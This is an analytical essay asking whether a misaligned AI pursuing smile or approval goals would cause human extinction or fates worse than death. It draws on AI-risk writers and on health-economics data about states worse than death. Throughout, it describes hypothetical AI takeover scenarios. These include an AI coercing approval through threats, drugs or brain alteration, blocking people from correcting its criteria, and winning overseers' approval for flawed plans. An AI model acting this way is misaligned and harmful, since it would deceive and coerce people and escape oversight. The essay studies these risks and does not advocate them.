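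Finally, the goal might require consciousness. This rules out pictures and severed tissue, but not minds that need fewer resources than human ones. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mentions a tiny agent with a happiness counter set to a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) as something that would never have appeared in an AI's training. If the AI takes such agents to be conscious and happy, it will replace people with them. So requiring consciousness does little to protect people who are alive now, but it makes it more likely that someone will be there to experience the outcome, provided the AI is right about which things are conscious.

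### The perfect smile classifier

Yudkowsky argues that a better classifier would not be enough, even though treating a picture of a smile as a smile looks like a classification mistake. He supposes that Hibbard teaches an AI a concept that covers exactly the human facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. Once the AI had its own nanotechnology, he writes, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

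Yudkowsky doesn't say whether anyone in this scene is alive. If the description is literal, the AI has removed the face from its owner, who is presumably dead, and is now copying the tissue listed in the middle row of the table. A face without a brain feels nothing, so this outcome is gruesome but is another version of extinction. But if only faces attached to living people count toward the goal, the AI will wire up the faces of whole people, who may be awake and terrified.

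Hibbard could reply that he would never call a severed face on wires a smile, so a classifier that matched his judgement would reject it. Whether this reply works depends on what he is shown. If he labels photographs of faces, he can label every one correctly without knowing what is behind the face, and the AI can change anything outside the frame without affecting his labels. If he sees the whole scene, he will reject it, but he is then judging whether he wants the scene, and that is much harder to teach than what a smile looks like.

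Yudkowsky finds the same problem in Hibbard's 2004 design, in which people's expressions of agreement help to define happiness. He expects the AI to mass-produce whatever its own concepts treat as similar to programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make. The resulting world would be full of people if the copies had to be conscious programmers, but would have none if recordings were similar enough.

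### Why a better concept of a human brings people back

The molecular smiley faces and the mannequins both come from a poor concept of a person, and in both stories everybody dies. Everybody also dies if the AI learns that only living human tissue counts. The outcome contains people who can suffer only if the AI learns that the smile must belong to a whole, conscious human being. A more accurate concept of a human can therefore turn extinction into something worse. An equally accurate concept of welfare would prevent this, but an AI can have an accurate concept of a human without having one of welfare.

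Yudkowsky and Soares tell a series of stories that fits this pattern in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scott Alexander's review of the book on Astral Codex Ten summarizes them. A company trains a chatbot called Mink to keep users engaged, and Mink later becomes superintelligent. In the simplest version, it cages people and forces them to chat day and night while expressing constant delight. With one minor complication, Mink prefers synthetic chat partners to real ones, so it kills all humans and talks to AIs it has designed to be perfectly engaged. With a slightly larger complication, strings of nonsense set off its engagement detector more strongly than conversation does, so it spends eternity having other AIs send it nonsense.

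People survive only in the version closest to what the company was training for, where they are kept in cages. Yudkowsky and Soares call that version a toy example and expect a real AI's goals to have many complications. Complications make extinction more likely, since each is another chance for something other than a person to satisfy the goal best. But a complication may also change what the AI wants from people without making them replaceable. In the last story, Mink comes to prefer angry partners to happy ones. If only humans counted as partners, it would have a reason to keep people alive and angry.

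### AIs that care slightly about humans

So far the AI has had a single goal, but a real one might have thousands. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, one of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that even a faint concern for people would be enough because people need so little.

They argue that an AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time isn't 95% nice, because it could behave that way for many reasons. They also distinguish having some human values from having all of them at a low weight. For example, they imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty. It might repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't consider this plausible, since anyone skilled enough to give an AI all the other values could probably include that one too.

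They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still change a parasite so that its larvae stop eating their way out of living animals. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another of the book's online resources, suggests that an AI might find some human states of mind as abhorrent as people find the parasite, and make "a new breed of humans" without music or loneliness.

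Yudkowsky and Soares then grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". They doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever they read about, and list ways in which this one could go wrong:

- The AI grants every wish, and somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It keeps people apart for safety and grants their wishes, and all but the most careful ruin their own minds or lives.
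- It builds them a small world and satisfies their spite along with their love.
- It holds them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all life forms equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
- It moves everyone into a simulation, where the first to master the system become dictators until the stars die out.

Humanity dies out in the wish for its destruction, and probably in the nematodes' paradise. In the other cases people live on in some form, often badly. So the list, which is an argument against hope, also gives premise 3 some support. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations and do not expect any of them. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also among the online resources, they say AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone.

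Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the opposing view in the comments on Soares's essay. He estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people, so even a tiny preference about them, for or against, would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on many odd goals, including treating fictional characters well. Greenblatt also argues from how few resources it would take to spare people. In his Redwood Research notes, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% if misaligned AIs take over. His reasons for optimism include the possibility that aliens or other outside parties would offer the AI something in return for sparing people. He later put the chance that an AI would care enough to spare people for its own reasons at about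 35%, though all of these figures are guesses.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't spare Earth merely because doing so required little sacrifice. An AI that had enclosed the sun would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's energy by leaving Earth its sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault would refuse. The comparison shows that a mere lack of sacrifice doesn't give an AI a motive to spare Earth, but Christiano and Greenblatt claim that an AI may have a small motive to do so, and that a small motive is enough when the sacrifice is this small.

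A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raises a better objection. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI that mildly likes having humans around may find a better use for every galaxy. The same applies to the table of smiles, where every unit goes to whatever scores best.

Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large that billionth is. He concedes that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep people alive, because it has no reason to favour whoever is using the matter now. But he thinks people often care in other ways. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

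One of Greenblatt's readers describes an AI that loses 1 point for each living human it kills, gains 1,000 points from each star it uses itself, and gains 10 from each star it gives to humans. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose eight billion points, as much as it could gain from eight million stars. It therefore spares everyone as long as doing so means giving up fewer than eight million stars. It gives them only what keeps them alive, because it gains a hundred times more from a star it uses itself. The reader considers such an AI very unlikely, since engineers who could instil that concern for living humans would probably have prevented the takeover.

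The AI in this example spares people because it loses points for killing those who already exist. If it instead gained a point for each human in existence, it could kill all eight billion and make eight billion others, using fewer resources than sparing the first group would take, without lowering its score. Christiano and Greenblatt's argument that sparing people would take few resources therefore works only if the AI's goal is about particular people. Otherwise, the AI may spend that billionth of its resources on substitutes.

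Greenblatt thinks such a goal is reasonably plausible, in the form of respect for what existing intelligent beings want. This respect follows something close to their welfare, unlike a bare reluctance to kill. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and put people in a shelter. He thinks an AI is less likely to want to do something terrible to the people now alive, because on reflection it would probably settle on a goal less specific than one about their condition. But this reason also counts against a goal of preserving them.

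Greenblatt and Soares both use the word "death" broadly, which partly obscures whether an AI's goal would need living people. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains, without their consent, to approve of it highly. His 25% for extinction therefore includes both a world with nobody in it and a world full of living people with rewired brains. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he would count it as killing us if the AI built an optimized facsimile of humanity.

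## When a life is worse than death and a future worse than extinction

Greenblatt counts rewired people as dead, which is convenient for estimating casualties but leaves open whether they would be better off dead. Death ends whatever is good and bad in a person's life, so her welfare from then on is zero. Living on is worse for her than dying if her welfare over the rest of her life adds up to less than zero.

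Whether a life is worse than death depends on all the time that remains. Let a year of excellent life be worth +1, and suppose that a prisoner faces one year of torment worth −3 and then 20 ordinary years worth +0.8 each. The total is +13, so enduring the torment is better for her than dying. If the torment lasts for all 21 years, the total is −63. The first year is the same in both cases, but a captive of an AI with a fixed goal may have no ordinary years ahead.

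Theories of welfare differ on what goes into the sum. Hedonism counts pleasure and pain, and desire theories count satisfied and frustrated desires. Objective-list theories use a longer list, which might include friendship, knowledge and freedom as goods, whether or not people want or enjoy them, and captivity or deception as evils.

Suppose an AI keeps a woman alone in a cell and gives her a drug that makes her mildly content. A hedonist would say she is better off than dead. A desire theorist must first decide which of her desires count. If the drug has removed her longing to leave, all her present desires may be satisfied, but the old longing may still count. On an objective-list theory, she has almost none of the things that make a life good, but lacking them can only reduce her welfare to zero. It can fall below zero only if the list also includes evils. Philosophers usually argue about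 such cases using Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like.

The theories mostly lead to the same conclusion if the AI tortures her. Sotala and Gloor observe that a mind suffering enormously will probably have unsatisfied preferences, fail to flourish, and lack most of the goods on an objective list. So premise 4, that people's condition is worse than death, is fairly secure for prolonged agony, but whether it holds for artificial contentment depends on which theory is right.

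### Values below zero

Health economists have spent decades trying to find out which states of health people consider as bad as being dead. They need to know this to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. NICE, the body that judges medicines for England's health service, describes the usual scale in its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). On this scale, 1 is perfect health and 0 is dead. Multiplying a condition's value by the years spent in it gives quality-adjusted life years. *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, explains that once dead is fixed at 0, anything worse than being dead needs a negative number.

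Interviewers get these numbers by asking people how much of their life they would give up to be in full health. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested a method that has since become standard. A participant compares ten years in some condition, followed by death, with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the participant finds the two equally good. If seven healthy years are as good as ten years in the condition, the condition's value is 7/10, or 0.7.

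Some participants would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the condition. For them, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the condition begins. The participant then compares this 20-year life with *x* healthy years followed by death, and the condition's value is now (*x* − 10)/10. Someone who finds four healthy years as good as the 20-year life would give up six healthy years to avoid the condition, so its value is −0.6.

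The method cannot produce a value below −1, because a participant who would rather die at once than live the 20 years has nothing left to trade. An older procedure had no such floor, so if someone needed nine healthy years to make up for one year in a condition, that year was worth −9. Janssen and colleagues report that the older procedure often gave extremely negative values, which researchers then rescaled to end at −1 using various arbitrary rules. The floor comes from the method and doesn't limit how bad a life can be. Sotala and Gloor note that future technology may allow worse states of mind than human biology now does.

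Janssen and colleagues interviewed 121 people in Rotterdam about ten conditions. The worst involved extreme problems with walking, everyday activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and moderate problems with washing and dressing. Its average value was −0.104, but the median was 0, and many answers clustered at 0 or −1. In *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022) propose that people have different thresholds of severity beyond which they would prefer death. If they are right, and an AI put everyone in the same condition, some people would find it worse than death and others would not.

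National surveys also disagree about which conditions fall below zero, the value given to being dead, and by how much. Rowen and colleagues (2026), in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 adults and valued the worst condition their questionnaire can describe at −0.567. Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, had valued the same condition at −0.285 after interviewing 996 people in England, although a later review criticized some of their interviews and their modelling. Devlin's team rated 5.1% of the questionnaire's 3,125 conditions worse than being dead, compared with over a third of the conditions on an older scale.

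The wording of the question matters too. *Does context matter?* found that people in the UK valued 12.2% of conditions as worse than being dead when the description gave no context, and 24.6% when they imagined having three months to live and limited support. In Ireland the share rose from 5.3% to 14.7%.

Some people live in conditions that score below zero on these scales. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied the British values to a survey of 7,169 adults in private households and found that 1.2% scored below zero. With the values for England, only 0.7% did. These people described their own health, but the scores were based on other people's preferences, so a score below zero doesn't show that someone would rather be dead.

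### What patients themselves report

Emily Rubin, a physician at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues interviewed 180 seriously ill patients between July 2015 and March 2016 about which conditions would be worse than death. She describes the interviews in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, one of the university's research centres. The patients were at least 60 years old and had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease, according to The Penn Gazette. They rated each condition they were asked about on a five-point scale from much better than death to worse than death.

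HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 124 of the 180 patients rated incontinence of bowel and bladder as bad as death or worse, 121 gave that rating to depending on a breathing tube, and 97 gave it to needing care around the clock. More than 70% rated life in a wheelchair somewhat or much better than death.

Sotala and Gloor cite this survey as evidence that some fates are worse than death, and write that most patients rated being fed through a tube or confined to bed that way. Rubin's summary is more careful and groups patients who rated a condition equal to death with those who rated it worse. She also doubts that most of these patients would choose to die if they became incontinent. Most of them were not in the conditions they were rating. People asked about a single impairment tend to think only about it and ignore the rest of life, and they predict poorly how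 they will feel once they get used to it.

People with locked-in syndrome have had to get used to being conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. Many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Theirs is about the closest medical condition to Yudkowsky's picture of people awake behind faces they can't control.

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave complete enough answers to analyse. These 65 rated their well-being from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Forty-seven (72%) rated it 0 or above and were classed as happy, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

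These figures probably make the condition look better than it is. The most miserable members may not have replied, and people who skipped the well-being questions were in more pain than those who answered them. Everyone also needed a helper to fill in the form, and may have wanted to please them. But even if all 103 people outside the analysis were unhappy, 47 of the 168, or 28%, would still have been happy.

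Zero on this scale is halfway between a person's best and worst times, so a rating below zero does not mean a life worse than death. The questions about dying are more relevant to that. Only 4 of the 59 people who answered wished for euthanasia, which was illegal in France. Yet 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped, and even among the happy, only half wanted it. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates what the patients meant by calling themselves happy. Perhaps some of them thought their lives were worth continuing, but not worth going through a medical emergency for.

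People who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. A later survey, described in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013, and nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life. This is evidence for adaptation, at least among those who survived to answer twice.

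### The gap between outsiders and patients

Caregivers and relatives tend to expect locked-in patients to have a worse quality of life than the patients themselves report, according to Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*. The gap is smaller for milder conditions, but in the same direction. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* reports that Dutch people with chronic back pain valued their own health 0.069 higher than the public valued it, and cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies with a similar result.

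Adaptation would explain this, and *Adaptation and illness severity* cites evidence that healthy people underestimate it. But a meta-analysis cited in *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* found that patients and the public give almost identical values when both judge a hypothetical condition. *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?* attributes most of the reported differences to the way researchers measure them. Healthy and ill people ranked conditions similarly, but their answers differed greatly when researchers used time trade-offs.

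All this is a reason to distrust the feeling that anyone in a condition described to us would be better off dead, but it is weaker evidence about life under an AI. Of the locked-in patients who answered fully, 64% lived at home, 55% had recovered some speech, and 82% were comfortable in their personal relationships. Anxiety and failure to recover speech were associated with unhappiness. An AI that counts smiles has no reason to provide a family or a means of communicating, and its captives might have much more to be anxious about.

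Being less aware might not help them either. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* reviews research on attitudes to severe brain damage, in which people judged a permanent minimally conscious state worse than a vegetative state with no awareness. It also warns against taking "worse than death" literally, since people who say this may not mean that the patient should die.

### Adding up a whole future

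For premise 5 the comparison is between two futures, one in which the AI quickly kills everyone and one in which it keeps or makes people to satisfy its goal. Both forfeit the good future that humanity might otherwise have had. That loss may be enormous, but it is the same on both sides and cancels. What remains is:

difference from extinction = (*N* × *w* × *T*) + (*p* × *V*) + *K*

Here *N* is the number of people, *w* is their average welfare per year and *T* is the number of years. *p* is the chance of an eventual rescue, and *V* is the value of that rescue. *K* is the weight given to not being killed, beyond the welfare a person loses by dying. A negative result means the future is worse than extinction.

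Suppose first that the AI keeps today's 8 billion people alive for 50 years with no chance of rescue, and that *K* is zero. If each year of each person's life is worth +0.1, the sum is 8 billion × 0.1 × 50, or 40 billion healthy years. If it is worth −0.1, the sum is −40 billion.

Health values cover only part of welfare, but they give some idea of what these numbers mean. A year at −0.1 is close to the average value that people in Rotterdam gave to extreme pain, extreme depression and near-total disability. They gave 0.176 to severe pain with extreme anxiety or depression and no other problems, so a year at +0.1 would be dreadful too. The difference between −0.1 and +0.1 is smaller than the gap between the values that Rowen and Devlin and their colleagues gave to the same condition. No one could tell with confidence whether such a life is above or below zero, and for 8 billion people that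 decides whether the result is positive or negative.

*K* could also reverse it. A loss of 40 billion healthy years is five years for each of 8 billion people. Anyone who values not being killed, apart from the life it preserves, at more than five healthy years per person will prefer this captivity to extinction. But the usual reason for giving *K* any weight is that people don't want to be killed, and much of that reason disappears if the captives would rather die.

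Now suppose that the AI kills everyone and manufactures 10^15 people who satisfy its goal better, each living for 50 years. At −0.1 a year, their lives add up to −5 × 10^15 healthy years, 125,000 times worse than before. *K* makes no difference to the comparison, because the present population dies in both futures. Even if the AI also spared the present 8 billion people, *K* would have to be worth 625,000 healthy years for each of them to make up for the manufactured lives.

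### Whether it matters to create a life

The formula as it stands expresses the total view, on which an outcome's value is the total welfare in it, no matter who has it. A happy manufactured person counts for as much as a happy person alive today. Person-affecting views hold instead that making existing people better off matters, but creating happy people does not make an outcome better. Suffering-focused views give suffering more weight than happiness, and the strictest hold that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering.

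On a strictly applied person-affecting view, the manufactured people may be no worse off for having been created, even in misery, because they would not have existed otherwise. Few people accept this. Many adopt what DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, calls the Asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create a life with more suffering than happiness and at best neutral to create one with more happiness than suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves on how hard it is to turn the second claim into an acceptable theory.

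The table compares the four futures with extinction when *p* and *K* are both zero.

| Future | Healthy years | Total view | Person-affecting view with the Asymmetry | Strictest suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion present people at +0.1 | +40 billion | Better | Better | Worse |
| 8 billion present people at −0.1 | −40 billion | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| 10^15 manufactured people at +0.1 | +5 × 10^15 | Far better | No better | Far worse |
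| 10^15 manufactured people at −0.1 | −5 × 10^15 | Far worse | Far worse | Far worse |

The views differ most on the third row, a universe full of barely tolerable lives. This outcome is a great success on the total view, has no value on the person-affecting view, and is a disaster on the last view. The outcomes in the second and fourth rows are bad on all three views.

The last column assumes that the lives contain at least some suffering, as nearly all lives do. By the same reasoning, another 50 years of today's world would also be worse than quick extinction. Many people think this refutes the strictest view. Even people who accept that view learn little from it about goals for an AI, because it implies that almost any future with people in it is worse than quick extinction.

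Milder suffering-focused views are harder to dismiss. They give extra weight to suffering, and the average *w* can hide how much of it there is. Suppose that 90% of people live at +0.5 and the other 10% at −3.5. The average is 0.45 − 0.35, or +0.1, so this future is still better than extinction on the total view. But if the population is 8 billion, 800 million people are in torment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) uses the term "normative exchange rate" for how much happiness it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. The ratio of happiness to suffering here is 0.45 to 0.35, so anyone who requires more than about 1.3 to 1 will judge this future worse than extinction.

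An s-risk is defined by the scale of its suffering, so it doesn't match any row of the table. Eight billion people at −0.1 for 50 years would be worse than extinction on all three views, but would not meet Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk. The suffering would not vastly exceed all past suffering on Earth, which includes that of billions of people and far more animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts a future with 10^25 unhappy beings as an s-risk even if it also has 10^35 happy ones.

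### The chance of rescue

So far *p* has been zero, but living people might one day escape, which extinction rules out. If a rescue restored humanity's prospects, *V* would include the good future that cancelled out earlier. Suppose that this future holds 10 billion people at +0.8 for 1,000 years, which is 8 × 10^12 healthy years. A 0.5% chance of rescue would then make up for the 40 billion healthy years lost at −0.1. If the future is longer or more populous, a smaller chance is enough.

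The rescue is worth much less on person-affecting views, because only its effects on people who already exist matter. If it comes halfway through the 50 years and raises everyone from −0.1 to +0.8, the gain is 8 billion × 0.9 × 25, or 180 billion healthy years. The chance of rescue would then have to exceed 22% for the expected gain to outweigh the loss.

On a suffering-focused view, *V* might even be negative. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, some wonderful and some containing suffering on an unprecedented scale. A rescued humanity would face that same range of futures, and the more weight someone gives to suffering, the less they would value that prospect.

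DiGiovanni discusses the argument that humanity should survive to keep its options open, since later generations may understand better what is worth doing. He replies that the futures with the most suffering tend to be those in which human values no longer guide what happens, so humanity has no options left to keep. An AI judges plans by its present goal, so it has a strong incentive to make sure that it and its successors keep that goal. If it can also prevent people from interfering, that goal may determine what happens for a very long time.

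This reply works only if the AI is almost perfectly secure. With a constant 0.1% chance of rescue each year, the chance over 50 years is about 5%, but the average wait is 1,000 years, so captivity that would otherwise last millions of years would almost certainly end early. For the reply to work, the yearly chance must fall towards zero as the AI grows stronger. That is plausible if, as premise 2 assumes, the AI can thwart anyone who tries to stop it, though a rival AI or a fault in its own design might still bring it down.

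Sotala and Gloor distinguish a world where miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point from one where they outnumber them across all the lives that will ever be lived. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept the first for the sake of happier generations later. A secure AI with a fixed goal turns the first kind of world into the second. The means it uses to reduce *p* also lengthen *T*. If it keeps 8 billion people at −0.1 for a million years, replacing those who die, the loss grows from 40 billion healthy years to 800 trillion.

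## Smiles and approval without the feeling behind them

How far a captive's welfare falls below zero depends on what the AI does to her, and a goal about people's expressions does not limit that. An AI that counts smiles gains nothing by making people feel better or worse.

### Bostrom's attempts to repair the goal

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how an AI could satisfy harmless-sounding goals in ways that violate their intent, which he calls perverse instantiation. Told to "make us smile", his AI paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a constant beaming smile. A commentary on the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that engineers might not anticipate this because human habits of thought lead them to imagine an AI that tells jokes and to filter out the alternatives. For the AI, it adds, jokes may be a laborious way of producing smiles.

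The engineers then forbid the AI to interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The new rule blocks one method but doesn't change the AI's goal, so people's faces look the same as before, and the people may be just as terrified.

Adding more prohibitions has the same weakness, because there are too many methods to list. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* describes an imaginary mouse in a maze. The mouse has three possible actions, which it can chain into 88,572 different sequences of up to ten. Engineers could inspect all three actions, find them harmless, and still be surprised by what the mouse does with them.

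Bostrom concludes that goals defined by expressions of satisfaction or approval are unpromising, and moves on to "make us happy". A terrified person with a beaming face would not satisfy this goal. But the engineers now have to define happiness in terms a computer can use, and the AI responds by putting electrodes in people's pleasure centres. The goal now refers to a brain state, which creates different problems.

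Wolf-Brenner thinks the idea of perverse instantiation is vague, since it depends on what the programmers intended. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that, by its own estimate, a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Its programmers hadn't intended that move, yet nobody calls it perverse. Wolf-Brenner is right that unexpected methods aren't bad in themselves, but freezing people's faces into smiles is bad because of what it does to them.

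Wolf-Brenner puts more of the blame on the wording. "Make us smile" doesn't specify what a smile is, whether the AI should maximize the number, length or intensity of smiles, or who "us" refers to. He points out that the result might be a lot of smiling corpses. An engineer who noticed this would probably add that the smiling people must be alive and awake. That could be the cruellest fix, because those people would then experience what was being done to them.

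A few failed attempts don't prove that every attempt will fail. The IEET commentary leaves open whether such outlandish possibilities become probable once an AI is advanced enough. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) rejects Bostrom's view that making a superintelligence behave ethically is especially difficult. Bostrom advises anyone who can't find a perverse instantiation of a goal to still worry that a cleverer machine will find one.

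### Agreement in Hibbard's 2004 design

Approval looks like a better target than smiles, because people normally approve of something only after judging it. Hibbard, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, gave human judgement a part in the design that replaced his hard-wired recognizer. It has two layers:

- A recognizer learns which things are humans and when they are happy. It earns its reward when the humans it currently recognizes agree with it.
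- An actor learns how to behave in the world. It earns its reward when people are happy, according to whatever the recognizer has learned so far.

Suppose the recognizer classifies a crying bride as unhappy. People correct it, so it learns that tears at weddings are often tears of joy, and the actor stops trying to prevent weddings. Hibbard thought a recognizer that keeps learning would be safer than a fixed one because the world will keep changing, especially once intelligent machines are in it.

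In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) specified that people should express satisfaction with their lives as a whole, and that the machine should try to help the least happy first. He preferred people's own expressions to a complex formula for well-being because these expressions leave each person free to judge.

A machine that concentrates on the unhappy might kill them, so Hibbard proposed continuing to count the dead, at the maximum unhappiness. On a scale from −10 to +10, a man in agony might score −9. If he dies, he scores −10 from then on, so the machine keeps him alive. But this rule means that no condition can count as worse than death. The machine would keep the man alive however long he had begged to die, as long as his misery was even slightly below the maximum. Hibbard recognized that inconsolable people were a problem, but hoped that a superintelligence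 would be able to console anyone. He left euthanasia to political debate.

Yudkowsky replied in 2006 that tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. In his reply, Hibbard relied on the broad consensus among humans about what things are. He expected a machine to learn from it both what a human is and what long-term life satisfaction is.

The design also has a defence that neither man mentioned. It rewards only the recognizer for agreement, and the recognizer classifies things but doesn't build them. The actor could build speakers, but it gets no reward for agreement itself.

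However, the actor has a stake in what the recognizer learns. If it cares about its future reward by whatever criteria apply then, it gains by getting people to agree that something easy to produce, such as Yudkowsky's hydrogen atoms, is happiness. If it cares only about happiness by its present criteria, it gains by preventing people from correcting those criteria.

Letting the humans the AI recognizes decide who is human is also circular. As long as only people are on the list, they will vote to keep speakers off it, but if enough speakers ever got on, their chirps would count as votes to add more.

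Hibbard's appeal to consensus is still a fairly good answer to the speakers, at least while people can freely correct the machine. But it fails when a frightened man says "Yes! Good job!" because he has seen what happens to people who don't. Everyone would agree that he is human and that he said yes, so consensus would not rule this case out.

### Getting approval from living people

Suppose an AI's goal is to have living people express approval of it, and it can't use loudspeakers instead. It has several ways to get people to do this, and their lives would be very different under each.

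| Method | What the person's life is like | Would a very capable AI still need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Much as it is now, and perhaps better if the AI has to earn her approval. It may only flatter her, as chatbots already do. | Only if the goal excludes quicker methods |
| Deception | Pleasant or unpleasant, but she is wrong about what the AI is doing | Mainly while people could still stop it |
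| Threat | Constant fear, with enough real punishment to keep the threat credible | Only if forced words count and changes to the brain don't |
| Drugs | Contented, dazed or ill, depending on the drug | Not once it can alter brains precisely |
| Altering the brain | Anything from bliss to agony, if the AI can produce approval separately from mood | Yes, if approval from altered people counts |
| Removing those who disapprove | Over for those it kills, and full of grief or fear for many who remain | Not for long, since it can make people who approve from birth |

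Of these methods, threats are the most certain to make people miserable, but rulers mostly use them when they have no better method. Threatened people tire, may rebel, and have to be watched. An AI that could make people approve by changing their brains would avoid these problems. The worst period for people might therefore come when the AI is strong enough to terrorize them but can't yet change their brains.

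Engineers could accidentally make that period permanent. If they foresee the AI using electrodes, they might forbid it to drug anyone or touch anyone's brain. But if the goal still counts words people are forced to say, threats may be the most productive method left. Like Bostrom's ban on touching facial muscles, this prohibition would make the AI switch methods, but this time the new method is worse for the people involved.

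An AI's goal could require people's approval to be sincere. Threats would then stop working, because someone who says yes out of fear doesn't sincerely approve. But people can sincerely approve of a doctor while in severe pain, and an AI might win the same approval from its captives by convincing them that their pain is unavoidable or that they deserve it. The requirement protects people better if they have to approve of their own lives rather than of the AI, because an AI can deceive someone about the cause of her pain much more easily than about whether she is in pain.

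Another option is for the AI to take an action only if its overseers, as they are now, would approve of it in advance. It would then gain nothing by drugging or threatening them later, because it isn't trying to bring about future approval. It could still choose plans that look better than they are. If it searches through enough plans, the one its overseers like best may appeal to them because they missed a flaw, such as suffering in a place they didn't think to examine.

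### Whether the cheapest method hurts

Whether premise 4 holds for an expression goal depends on whether the most efficient way to get the expression happens to hurt. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of chickens. People breed them in huge numbers because nobody can yet make the same meat more cheaply, and their usefulness "has not exactly led to excellent living conditions". Few farmers want their chickens to suffer, but the chickens suffer because farmers keep costs down.

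The book also discusses dogs, which people bred from wolves because wolves made poor pets. Dogs generally live better than farmed chickens, perhaps partly because of what their owners want from them. A cheerful dog is usually a healthy one, whereas people can eat a chicken whether or not it was cheerful. But people's preferences about appearance can also harm dogs, and many pugs struggle to breathe because people like flat faces.

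Yudkowsky and Soares use both animals to argue that an AI would replace us with something it liked better, not that people would survive. If some people did survive, though, the comparison raises the question of how closely the expression the AI wants depends on their welfare, and a frozen smile doesn't depend on it at all.

That gives the best case for premise 4. An AI keeps people alive and awake with their faces fixed in a smile. One of them develops a painful disease of the spine that won't kill her. She can't complain, and nobody looking at her would guess anything was wrong. The AI never gives her a painkiller because it would add no smiles, even though it might take only a millionth of the resources the AI spends feeding her.

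The effects of this neglect accumulate. Suppose that each year 2% of the captives who are not yet in severe pain develop a condition that causes it, and that the AI treats only conditions that would shorten their lives. After 50 years, 64% of the captives are in severe pain. Many locked-in patients report good lives despite their paralysis, but unlike the captives, they have people around them who want to know how they feel.

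The first argument against this is that consciousness takes resources too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says a human body needs at least 100 watts. If keeping people permanently unconscious saved even one watt per person, the AI could maintain 100 smiling people on the power that 99 conscious ones need. Unconscious people also don't struggle. So an AI that is indifferent to feelings may well eliminate those feelings altogether, unless its goal specifically requires people to be awake.

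Approval gives the AI a better reason to avoid hurting people, since contented people approve more readily. If it wants someone to say each evening, and mean it, that she is satisfied with her life, a toothache makes that less likely, so the AI has a reason to fix the tooth. It also has a reason to relieve her loneliness or boredom, as far as they affect her answer. If the AI can alter brains, the simplest method might be to lift her mood that way, since she would then judge everything more favourably.

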